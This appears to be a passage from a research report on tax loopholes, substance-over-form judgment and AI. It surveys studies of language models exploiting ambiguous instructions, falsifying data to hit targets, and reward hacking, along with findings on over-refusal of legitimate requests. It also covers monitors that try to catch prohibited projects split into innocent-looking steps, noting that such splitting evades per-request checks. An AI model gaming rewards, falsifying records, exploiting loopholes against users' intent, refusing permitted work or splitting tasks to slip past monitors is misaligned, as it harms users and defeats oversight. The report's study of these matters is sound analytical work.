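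Fratrič and colleagues then compared only the structures that did business in all four main countries in the model. These had the same revenue, so a neutral tax system would have left them with nearly the same profit. Instead, their profits clustered at distinct levels. Structures in the most profitable group relied on two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times each, compared with at most 0.6 times in the other groups, which suggested that the Dutch part of the scheme was behind the difference.

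This comparison is a numerical version of substance over form, because it tests whether the same business owes different amounts of tax depending on its paperwork. It can't distinguish loopholes from incentives, though, because legislatures often want people to pay less tax if they choose a particular form, and such an incentive would produce the same kind of step.

The second stage has the same weakness. Fratrič and colleagues labelled the most profitable structures as avoidance, so a company that saved the same amount through an intended tax break would have counted as an avoider. Another program then learned rules to describe the labelled structures. The rules caught about 67% of them and wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the rest. (The paper gives the two underlying rates the other way round, but only this order fits its other figures.)

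The language model translated plain English into Prolog, for example the condition that a company is based in Ireland but managed from elsewhere. Even the larger models made too many mistakes, and Fratrič and colleagues call translation the main obstacle to wider use. They also chose which laws to include based on a known scheme. An agency looking for an unknown scheme would have to translate far more law, and could miss the loophole by leaving out one provision.

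### Ambiguous instructions

Some loopholes depend on a phrase with two meanings. In one experiment from *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), a model has a stock of gold rings and is told to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user asks for "some" rings. Giving one ring arguably complies, though most people who ask for some rings want more than one.

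In the experiments with this kind of request, Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single item in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. Both models always answered correctly when asked directly whether the user wanted one item or more, so misunderstanding does not explain this. Neither gave away more items when the items were cheap or plentiful, although people probably would. The models therefore seem to have applied a fixed strategy instead of weighing what was at stake.

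Another experiment used tax rules that were ambiguous because they had no commas. Suppose a 30% rate applies to anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and everyone else pays 10%. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated owes 30% if the donation is enough by itself, but 10% if residence in Texas is always necessary. The researchers also tested the rule with the two rates swapped. If a model read both versions the same way, the client's rate would average 20%, but if it chose whichever reading helped the client, the client would pay 10% both times.

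The larger models leaned toward the reading with the lower payment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet most of all, but none came close to choosing it every time. It is unclear whether they believed this went against what the government wanted. Llama 3.1 70B predicted only 7% of the time that the government would prefer the higher payment, and some models reasoned that high rates can reduce revenue. A card game with the same grammar avoids this problem, because the larger models nearly always recognised that an opponent would want them to score fewer points. Several still chose the reading that gave them more.

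These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their instructions gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's. The tax rule also has no discernible purpose that a judge could use to choose between the readings. Any tax adviser would pick the cheaper one, and a court might well accept it. The rings example is closer to circumvention, since the models could state what the user wanted but withheld it.

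### Recognising one's own loopholes

SocioHack's trained model was much worse at identifying what it had done. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review the loopholes it had discovered, it flagged an average of only 37% as exploitative. Yet when Gemini judged whether a plan and an amendment concerned the same loophole, it agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs. The people were told to "match the mechanism, not the wording", and Gemini was similarly asked about the underlying vulnerability.

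The contrast is real but smaller than it appears from the numbers. Gemini and Qwen3 are different models, and Gemini had an easier task because it could learn from the amendment where the weakness was, whereas Qwen3 had to notice it unaided. Models in the Korean penalty cases also did better when they were given written reasons to choose from.

Qwen3 may also have been right not to flag some plans, such as those that mostly recommended comparing prices. But if about 6% of Gemini's matches were wrong, as in the checked sample, those errors can't account for the 63% that Qwen3 didn't flag. The 37% is a hit rate, and without a false-alarm rate it doesn't show how well Qwen3's reviews would work as a filter.

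Gemini made few errors, but two of them show that wording can mislead even a model that usually matches mechanisms. In the drug-patent system, one plan bought delay from generic companies through settlements. The amendment banned the same practice under a different name, "reverse payments", and Gemini missed the match. In another case, shared vocabulary misled it. A plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes did exactly what a ban on such boxes required, but Gemini treated it as exploiting the weakness that the ban had closed.

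Models do much better at recognising their own plain misconduct. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety limits. One task required at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and one model rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others. Eleven of the 12 models committed violations. When later asked to judge their own conduct, they called between 61% and 96% of those violations unethical. GPT-5.5, for example, did so in 14 of 17 cases.

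METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gave different answers on different tasks about whether its cheating was what the user wanted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked the model ten times whether one of its plans to cheat on a programming test respected the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was in line with what the user wanted.

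The most likely explanation is that falsifying records breaks a stated rule and using a loophole does not. In SocioHack, self-review worked fairly well on plans that openly raised legal or ethical issues. It mostly failed on plans that relied on an unclear procedure or on the interaction of two institutions, which are the plans that require substance-over-form judgment. Training may make the problem worse, because SocioHack rewards plans for avoiding anything that looks like a violation.

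A model that recognizes a violation may still commit it. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task, and the models in Li and colleagues' study condemned most of the violations they had committed. A company that wants to catch loopholes should therefore have a separate model review the plans instead of relying on the first model to restrain itself.

### Whether refusal follows form

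Many developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training may not prevent loophole-hunting. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when told bluntly to "hack this system and find a loophole". When the prompt instead offered points for good outcomes, the models almost never refused and still produced loopholes. Models also refused the blunt request much more often when the planted loopholes were set in realistic institutions than when the same loopholes were set in invented worlds.

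Refusal seems to have depended on how the request was labeled rather than on what the model would produce. But the blunt prompt also left out the table of points and the constraints, so the label was not the only difference between the prompts. Wording can also be fair evidence of intent, since someone who asks to hack a system reveals more about their aims than someone who asks for the cheapest flight. A careful human adviser would consider the wording too, but would also look at the plan before handing it over.

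The opposite mistake is to refuse someone who has a good reason to break a rule. *Blind Refusal* tests for this with 1,290 invented requests. In most of them, the rule is unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without authority, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. A journalist under an authoritarian censor is one example. The rest are controls with sound rules. Across 18 versions of current models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, the models gave usable help with 4.2% of the controls and 24.6% of the other requests.

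The models paid some attention to substance, since they were almost six times as likely to help when the rule did not deserve obedience or the user had a good excuse. They still declined three-quarters of these requests. Some refusals were due to dangerous information, but the models declined about 60% of the requests even when those involving such information were excluded. In 57.5% of these cases the models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, though human reviewers thought the automated grader was too quick to count such discussion. The models often identified what was wrong with the rule and then declined because the user was asking to break it.

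The "declined" category includes answers that suggested an appeal or a lawyer, because the user had asked for a way around the rule. Some of those answers may have been good advice. Models that helped more often were not clearly better at judging when to help. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the defective or excusable cases but also with 33.5% of the controls.

The requests in *Blind Refusal* openly propose to break a rule, whereas the plans in *SocioHack* are presented as compliant, so neither study tests a user who openly asks for help with a lawful loophole. Together they suggest that refusal depends to a considerable degree on the form of the request. Models usually refuse open requests to get round a bad rule, but they usually help maximise points under a sound one, even if the answer defeats the rule's purpose.

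As a result, a legislative drafter who asks a model to attack a proposed law and find its loopholes might get a refusal, while a tax adviser who asks for the lowest possible tax bill gets a plan. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes as well as filtering prompts, which would treat the two requests more sensibly. But whoever reviews the plans must be able to recognise a loophole written in the language of compliance.

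## Detecting a prohibited project split into innocent-looking steps

Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes, which is harder when no single request produces the outcome. Someone can divide a prohibited project into ordinary-looking tasks, give them to a model on different days, and combine the results elsewhere. A monitor that checks one request at a time is like a judge who sees only one of Gregory's steps. To detect the project, the monitor must first identify which requests belong together.

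### The three step tests applied to a monitor

Courts developed the step transaction doctrine for tax law, and it offers three tests for deciding whether to treat separate steps as one transaction. Suppose an office asks a model to find suppliers of a magnetic sensor, draft a request for quotes, compare freight routes through other countries, and fill in a customs form. Importers do this every day, but the same four tasks could also deliver a controlled product to a buyer who is not allowed to have it.

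| Test | Question about the requests | What the monitor must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Was the later step already fixed when the first request arrived? | A signed order from the final buyer, or a task list or script that will carry out the later steps |
| Mutual interdependence | Would the early steps make sense without the later ones? | What each request produced, where the product went next, and whether the user had another use for it |
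| End result | Did the user plan all the steps as means to one outcome? | A stated goal, a shared target, or messages that explain the choice of route |

The binding commitment test should produce few false alarms, but it depends on a document that users have little reason to show the model. The interdependence test misses many prohibited projects because most steps are useful by themselves. A price quote, for instance, is useful whether or not anyone ships the goods. The end result test is the broadest, so a monitor that uses it has to look for a specific prohibited outcome rather than a general aim such as keeping a company in business.

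A monitor also has a harder task than a court because it has to judge steps as they happen. The Justices in *Gregory* knew that Averill had dissolved after six days, but an observer on the day it received the shares would have seen only a new company with some assets.

### A law that joins cash deposits by purpose

American banks must report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Federal law (31 U.S.C. 5324) bans splitting a transaction "for the purpose of evading" such a report. Each smaller transaction is lawful on its own, but making them for that purpose is an offence.

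The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned a gambler, Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino in Reno $160,000. He arrived with $100,000 in cash, and a casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Ratzlaf learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought several checks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

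Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the transactions to avoid the reports. But the penalty clause covered only a person "willfully violating" the ban, so the Court held, 5–4, that prosecutors had to prove he knew the splitting itself was illegal. Congress responded by deleting "willfully" from the structuring law, according to Williams in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. The current penalty clause, as printed in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to "whoever violates this section". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the reports, but no longer that the defendant knew about the ban.

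The majority had worried about people who split deposits for reasons that are not sinister, such as a shop owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others feared burglary or wanted to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Since the amendment, most of these people have probably been committing an offence, because they intend to prevent the report, whatever their deeper motive. A shop owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week because that is all the cash the shop has taken in commits no offence, even though the bank's records for the two shops could be identical.

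A monitor that combines separate requests has the same difficulty. A suspicious pattern is a reason to look for evidence of purpose, and in Ratzlaf's case that evidence came from his conversation with the casino official and his own admission, not from the banks' transaction records. No bank saw more than one check, while the casino received all of them.

### Reading one request or the whole sequence

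*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested monitors on simulated conversations between a user and an AI agent. In 582 of them, the user pursued a harmful goal through three to thirteen smaller requests, and another 583 were innocent counterparts. Additional versions of the harmful conversations had unrelated requests mixed in. The monitor gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of innocent conversations.

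The open model Gemma 4, used as the monitor, caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations when it read only the agent's current message and 95.6% when it read everything so far. The two setups also differed in what it judged, which was the agent's action in the first and the intent of the tasks together in the second. In a third setup, it read everything so far but judged only the agent's latest action. It caught 94.3%, so almost all of the gain came from the extra context.

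Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm was well timed, meaning that it came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it completed the goal. The monitor that judged the tasks together raised a well-timed first alarm in only 17% of harmful conversations. The best monitor, which extracted suspicious passages and then scored them, did so in 50%. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early warning is useful to an investigator, but a company that blocks users automatically would block some before the agent had done anything harmful.

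The conversations are somewhat limited as evidence because Gemma wrote the agent's side of every one and simulated the results of its actions, although other models also served as monitors. The 10% allowance is also generous. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the 78.4% and 95.6% monitors would both be wrong about at least 99.8% of their flags.

Other researchers have combined requests from separate conversations. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three detectors built on the same model, using 336 simulated user histories. The simplest judged each session alone. The second collected the 20 messages in a user's history that most resembled known components of an attack and judged them together.

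For the Magnet detector, experts first list the components that a prohibited project needs, such as a form that captures passwords and an email template for a phishing scam. A model then reads what the assistant produced in each session and marks which components are present. Magnet combines the marks from all of a user's sessions and raises an alarm when they cover a large enough share of one project's list. Repeated or unrelated sessions don't increase that share.

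The published figures fit an even split between 168 harmful histories and 168 others. On that assumption, the results were as follows.

| Detector | Harmful histories caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 (1.8%) |
| Most suspicious messages together | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 (4.2%) |
| Magnet's inventory | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 (3.6%) |

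Joining the sessions caught 51 more harmful histories but also raised three more false alarms. That is a good result in a test where half of the histories are harmful. But among 10,000 users with one offender, the same rates would produce about 357 false alarms and a 75% chance of catching the offender.

Magnet comes closest to the interdependence test, since it looks for products that combine into a harmful whole. Isak and Dressman leave out the user's stated intent because a user can easily misstate it. The hard case for such a detector is a web developer who builds login pages, writes password-reset emails and sets up servers for a living. The comparison histories apparently came from ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks, so they probably included few such developers. The evaluation also covered only two kinds of harm, and Magnet can detect only projects that an expert has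 already broken down into components.

### Unrelated requests and other people's traffic

A user's own innocent requests can make it harder for a monitor to find the few that are part of a prohibited project, and unrelated requests from many other users create more chances for a false alarm.

The first problem was serious for the monitors in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), which had to tell harmful users from innocent ones. The paper scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen innocent one. Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 on single requests and 0.86 when it read up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests together. A smaller model, already fine-tuned for the task, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent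 ones, because new innocent requests soon displaced the suspicious ones. But false alarms still rose considerably for every detector as the share of innocent requests grew.

In contrast, adding innocent sessions made little difference to any of the detectors in Isak and Dressman's study. Adding copies of one attack session did hurt the detector that kept only 20 messages, because the copies crowded out the other steps. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't establish how much innocent work can be added before a monitor misses an attack. They do suggest that detection depends heavily on what the monitor keeps in memory.

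*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), describes a system that addresses the second problem, even when the requests come from different accounts. A monitor that uses little compute scores every request, and the system groups requests with similar content across all users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among ordinary coding and web conversations and counted an attack as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests.

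| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the higher level of traffic, the system could also catch 85% of attacks while refusing 4.30% of innocent conversations, compared with 9.01% for the ordinary monitor. Among 27,200 innocent conversations, that is about 1,170 refusals instead of 2,450. The advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows, and a real service has far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one.

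Grouping by similarity brings back the problem of labels. It can separate related tasks that are described in different words, and it can group together strangers who are fixing the same software bug. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues dealt with the first problem by letting the monitor consult several neighbouring groups. Solving the second depends on the language model that makes the final decision.

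Joining requests also takes computing time. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message reads a total of 2,485 messages over a 70-message conversation, unless it can reuse its earlier work. The cross-account system avoids most of this by comparing each request with short summaries of the groups and rarely calling the language model. About 99% of requests took hardly longer than under the ordinary monitor.

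### How slowly weak evidence accumulates

Even a monitor that joins the right requests may have weak evidence. Suppose one project in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor sees eight steps, each 1.5 times as likely in a harmful project as in an innocent one. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. If the steps are independent, each multiplies the odds by 1.5:

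1.5 × 1.5 × … (eight times) = 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6

The new odds are about 25.6 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.26%. The evidence has raised the odds of guilt about 26 times, but the user is still innocent in about 390 cases out of 391.

Counting projects makes the result less surprising. Suppose 100 of a million projects are harmful, and each step occurs in 60% of harmful projects and 40% of innocent ones. On average, all eight steps would occur in 1.7 of the harmful projects and about 655 of the innocent ones. A project would have to include 23 such steps before it was at least as likely to be harmful as innocent.

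The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent within each group, meaning that seeing one step doesn't change the chance of seeing another, either among innocent projects or among harmful ones. Real projects often break this condition. Anyone who builds a login page will probably ask about storing passwords and sending reset emails, whether the site is honest or not. If the eight steps came in two bundles of four that always occurred together, the monitor would have only two pieces of evidence. The odds would rise by a factor of 2.25, for a probability of about 0.02%.

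Dependence between the steps can also strengthen the evidence. Each of the eight steps may be common among innocent people while the combination is very rare. If the full set occurred in 1% of harmful projects but only one in a million innocent ones, finding it would multiply the odds of harm by 10,000 and make harm about as likely as not. A monitor therefore needs an estimate of how often innocent people take all eight steps, which it can't get by multiplying the rates for single steps.

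The choice of steps can also mislead. A monitor that searches a history of 400 requests and keeps only the eight that look worst will find something suspicious in many innocent histories. The figure of 1.5 would apply only if the monitor had chosen the steps in advance and also counted the ones it failed to find.

Evidence of purpose can make a harmful project likely when many ambiguous steps do not. Suppose the monitor also finds a message describing the project as a way round a legal ban, and such a message is 1,000 times as likely in a harmful project as in a harmless one. If this evidence is independent of the steps, the probability that the project is harmful rises from 0.26% to about 72%. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the example shows why the cash law requires more than a pattern of deposits for a conviction.

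### Evidence of purpose in real cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. The record of the whole attack was in the group's software, so Claude would have had little evidence for applying the binding commitment test.

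The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Claude had received thousands of requests, several per second at the peak, targeting many organisations. A real security firm might also send many requests, but it would have its clients' permission. Evidence of permission, or of its absence, would therefore help a monitor more than another suspicious scan.

Some users state their purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy German-made sensors and other goods through intermediaries. The requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier lookups "seem individually mundane", according to the report. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. A monitor that compared the briefings with the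 quote requests would have had direct evidence for the end result test.

A later request can also show what earlier ones were for. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full aim. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Within hours of an apparently failed test of a guided rocket, the group asked Claude why it had failed. That request would make the purpose of the earlier programming much clearer, although the group already had its software by then.

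In other cases, the purpose remains unclear even when all the steps are viewed together. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to compile a collection of venom toxins and design new ones. The researcher's stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could produce incapacitating agents. The company concluded that it could not reliably identify intent in such technical fields, and that a classifier (an automated filter) could not prevent harm while protecting beneficial research. More context about the research would not necessarily help, because both purposes require much of the same work.

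These reports are good evidence that people do split prohibited projects into innocent-looking steps. They are much weaker evidence of how well monitoring works, because they cover only the cases that one company found and chose to publish. They don't include how many projects the company missed or how many innocent users it investigated.

### Several accounts and several companies

Most of the research assumes a company can connect a user's requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume it can trace them all to one person, and Isak and Dressman link only requests from the same user ID. To deal with multiple accounts, Isak and Dressman suggest checking details that are harder to change, such as payment methods, devices and internet addresses.

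Companies already use some of these links. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless. In one campaign, Anthropic linked the accounts using evidence that included identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. This fits the interdependence test well, because one answer about data analysis is useful to anybody, but tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts make sense mainly as a collection. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Anthropic says industry partners corroborated some of the attributions.

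A shared account or a link between accounts is a reason to compare requests, but it doesn't show that they serve the same project. One account in Anthropic's September report belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so combining that account's requests would mix their separate work. In another case, the company linked nine accounts to a team building software for military drones, but eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

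Linking requests within one company's records doesn't help if a user spreads the steps across several providers. The September report describes a network of dating apps that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, and used other companies' models to suggest replies and produce pictures. No single exchange revealed the deception, and each provider saw only its own part, as each bank saw only one of Ratzlaf's checks. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers. Routine sharing would catch more, but companies would also pass on more information about innocent customers, and one company's mistaken suspicion of a person could spread to all the others.

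### The cost to legitimate users

A monitor that joins requests must keep records of what people ask, sometimes for months. Pramod and colleagues call monitoring a form of surveillance, and one of their experiments shows how it can burden people whose requests led to nothing. They changed the harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that evaluated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these on most models, apparently because the subject sounded harmful. Some of those users may deserve attention because they asked for something harmful, but a monitor that flags a refusal as a harmful act misreports what the agent did.

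If the inventory never shrinks, heavy users are at particular risk of being mistaken for offenders. Suppose each innocent session has a 1% chance of adding a particular component. The chance that the inventory contains it is about 10% after 10 sessions and 63% after 100. A professional who uses a model all day could therefore look like an offender just from ordinary work. Deleting old entries would reduce this risk but would also make it easier to miss slow projects. The cash law involves a similar choice, and its heavier penalty for a pattern of illegal activity applies only when the pattern involves more than $100,000 within 12 months.

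The response to a flag should depend on how strong the evidence is. At a probability of 0.26%, a closer automated check may be justified, but a ban would almost always punish an innocent person. A company could also ask the user what the project is for and whether anyone can confirm it, which would help the web developer and the security tester with a client's permission. For advanced biology, Anthropic favours programmes that give access to verified users. These programmes obtain some evidence of purpose before the work begins, but an independent researcher may find it much harder to prove an honest purpose than someone backed by a recognised institution.

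## Observed use by tax authorities, advisers and courts

Tax authorities can investigate only a few of the cases they see, and for years they have used machine learning to choose which ones. These older systems mostly look for unusual numbers in tax returns, whereas a language model could read the contracts, emails and opinion letters behind the numbers. There is far more public evidence about the older systems than about language models in this use.

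### How the IRS chooses returns to audit

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) examines three machine-learning projects:

- For individuals, a model learns how the lines of a tax return usually relate to each other and suggests the top three issues for an auditor to examine.
- For companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, the Line Anomaly Recommender gives a risk score to each line of the return and to the return as a whole.
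- For large partnerships, a model produces a list of risky returns, and IRS staff choose which ones to audit.

All three use unsupervised learning, which means they look for patterns without examples that somebody has labelled as compliant or abusive.

An unusual number can be a good lead. For example, the insurance premiums that Sunil Patel's medical businesses deducted might have stood out for businesses of their size. But the deduction alone would not show that commercial insurers charged less or that much of the money was returned, and the court needed those facts to decide that the arrangement lacked substance. A widely sold shelter might also be harder to find this way, because its figures look more normal as more taxpayers use it.

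There is little evidence that the models improve audits. TIGTA found that the IRS could not readily demonstrate an improvement, because it had no process for comparing the models with earlier methods. The IRS estimated that the model for individual returns could add $26.1 million in tax assessments a year, but that gain would come from moving 14 employees from sorting returns to auditing them, not from choosing returns better. Pilot results suggested that another model for individual returns would produce more tax per hour of auditing but also more audits that changed nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy it.

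### The partnership audits

Partnerships are an obvious place to look for disguised arrangements. They pay no income tax themselves but pass their profits and losses to their partners. Those partners may also be partnerships, so an auditor may have to trace a transaction through many layers. The huge deduction in *Otay*, for example, came from a series of partnership transactions.

TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that the number of returns from partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 for 2011 to 334,686 for 2023. Over the same period, the share the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%. To choose audits better, the IRS built a model that included the kinds of transaction tax specialists had listed as risky, and ran it on returns for 2021.

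| Stage | Returns |
|---|---|
| Analysed by the model | 282,884 |
| Identified for consideration | 1,617 |
| Shortlisted by the IRS | 150 |
| Selected for audit, including four added for related transactions | 82 |
| Closed by the end of 2025 | 36 |
| Closed with no change to the return | 33 |

The IRS changed nothing in 92% of the closed cases, compared with 47% of all partnership audits for 2021. The other three closed cases ended either with an adjustment or without an audit, and TIGTA redacted the number in each group.

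The comparison probably understates the programme's performance. The IRS told TIGTA that audits ending in no change tend to close sooner, and 46 of the 82 cases were still open or had not started. If all 46 led to a change, the final no-change rate would be about 40%. The results also depend on IRS staff as well as the model, because staff made the last two rounds of selection.

Even the final rate won't show how well the programme detects abuse. An auditor may find nothing because a scheme is well hidden, and an adjustment may only correct an honest mistake. To measure substance-over-form judgment, the IRS would need to record the reason for each adjustment and have specialists examine a random sample of the returns the model did not select.

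The IRS ran the model only once, which excluded 2,204 returns filed after February 2023. Partnerships whose tax year ends after December can file later, so a partnership's year-end could determine whether the model analysed its return. TIGTA warned that large partnerships could use this to evade a layer of review, and the IRS agreed to run the selection several times a year.

Flagging more returns would not help much without people to audit them. In a separate project, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships about discrepancies in their balance sheets. It received no reply from 163 and rejected the replies of another 182, but it audited none of them, citing limited resources and the approaching legal deadline. The unit responsible for partnerships and similar entities had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year.

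### Where language models appear

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 reported in August 2022. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 43 of them concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of these, the AI produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to start an audit or investigation.

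The uses that clearly involve language are mostly more routine. The IRS has chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions, and one that explains cryptocurrency transactions to criminal investigators. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes how the agency also uses AI to rewrite notices in simpler language, with an official checking the result. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports a generative AI program that processes requests to the IT help desk. None of these tasks requires deciding whether an arrangement is what its documents call it. Another project, which analyses past tax appeals to improve future audits, is closer to legal judgment, but GAO's short description does not establish that it uses a language model.

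FedScoop searched the IRS entries in the public inventory for "enforcement" and "collections" and found neither word. That is weak evidence that the IRS doesn't use AI for enforcement. Of the 126 uses that GAO counted, 65 were exempt from publication because they were sensitive or were research projects, and an entry could describe enforcement as "compliance". Danny Werfel, a former IRS commissioner, told Money (2026) that the agency had begun to "deploy and scale AI for the purposes of tax enforcement".

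The head of the IRS wants an "AI-first IRS", according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Workforce cuts may hold back its adoption of AI. GAO found that the IRS's research and analytics group had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. Officials also warned that fewer audits would mean less data for training future models.

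The British and Australian tax authorities also rely on data matching. Britain's HMRC uses a system called Connect to compare tax returns with information from banks, property records and other sources. The Australian Taxation Office compares each person's deductions with those of similar taxpayers and can prompt the person to check a high claim before filing. Both methods are well suited to finding undeclared income or inflated expenses, but less so to assessing a scheme like Project Soy, where the government and the taxpayer agreed on what had happened and disagreed about whether the law allowed the result.

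### Advisers' tools

Several companies sell software that suggests ways to reduce a client's tax. The savings these companies advertise are a poor guide to whether the software can distinguish planning from abuse, because an abusive scheme may save more than a legitimate one until somebody challenges it. A more useful test would be to give the software a case like *Gregory* and see whether it warns the adviser.

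Other tools predict what a court would decide. The best known come from Blue J, a Canadian company that has published predictions about tax cases and now also sells a research assistant built on a language model. In its original predictors, the user answers questions about the facts, and a machine-learning model compares the answers with past decisions. Like the Prolog programs for tax statutes, these predictors leave much of the substance-over-form judgment to the user, and an adviser may describe a client's purpose too generously.

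A prediction about an economic substance case is good evidence of skill only if the company published it before the ruling and it is more accurate than a simple guess. The government won *Patel*, *Liberty Global* and *Otay*, so a program that always predicted a government win would have been right all three times. A better test would include cases that taxpayers won, such as *Summa Holdings*, and check whether the tool identified the issue that divided the judges. In *Liberty Global* that issue was whether the doctrine was relevant, which a questionnaire about profit and purpose could miss.

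*IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the IRS office that oversees tax professionals published guidelines on generative AI in June 2026. The office asks firms to exercise due diligence on what the AI produces and to pass savings from its use on to clients (Gaetano, 2026, *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*). Due diligence should catch an invented court case or a misquoted statute, but an adviser who only compares each step with the tax code might miss a tax shelter like the one in *Gregory v. Helvering*.

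### Disclosure rules and the missing promoter

Mandatory disclosure rules also help tax authorities find shelters without relying on audits, by requiring people to report certain schemes. Michel (2026), in *Indicator deep dive*, a post for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, traces these rules to the United States in 1984. At first they applied only to promoters, the people who sold the shelters. From 2000 the US also required taxpayers to report any listed transaction they used, the category that supplied most of the schemes in Shelter Check. It later added schemes with certain features, known as hallmarks.

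Some hallmarks concern how an adviser sells a scheme. For example, a client may have to keep the scheme confidential or pay a fee that rises with the tax saved. Others concern what the scheme does, such as exploiting tax losses or turning highly taxed income into lightly taxed capital gains. A hallmark works as a rule that helps enforce a standard. Anyone can check whether a fee depends on the tax saved, and the authority can decide later whether the scheme is abusive. Reporting a scheme is not an admission that it fails.

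Few countries adopted the disclosure rules that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, recommended in 2015. Coverage grew when the European Union required its members to introduce such rules. But Michel reports that the Tax Justice Network's index data from November 2026 show a decline in mandatory reporting, and that AI is creating new challenges for tax transparency. The index scores countries on their laws, so this decline does not mean that tax avoidance has fallen. The network campaigns for more disclosure, but its reasoning is sensible. Its *Reporting of Tax Avoidance Schemes* explains that without reports, tax authorities find it harder to choose audits and identify ambiguities in the law.

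Language models could make the hallmarks that concern how tax schemes are sold less useful. If a business owner with an ordinary chatbot subscription asks for a way to reduce a tax bill and receives a workable shelter, the owner has signed no confidentiality agreement and pays the same subscription fee however much tax the shelter saves. The scheme also has no human promoter to file a report.

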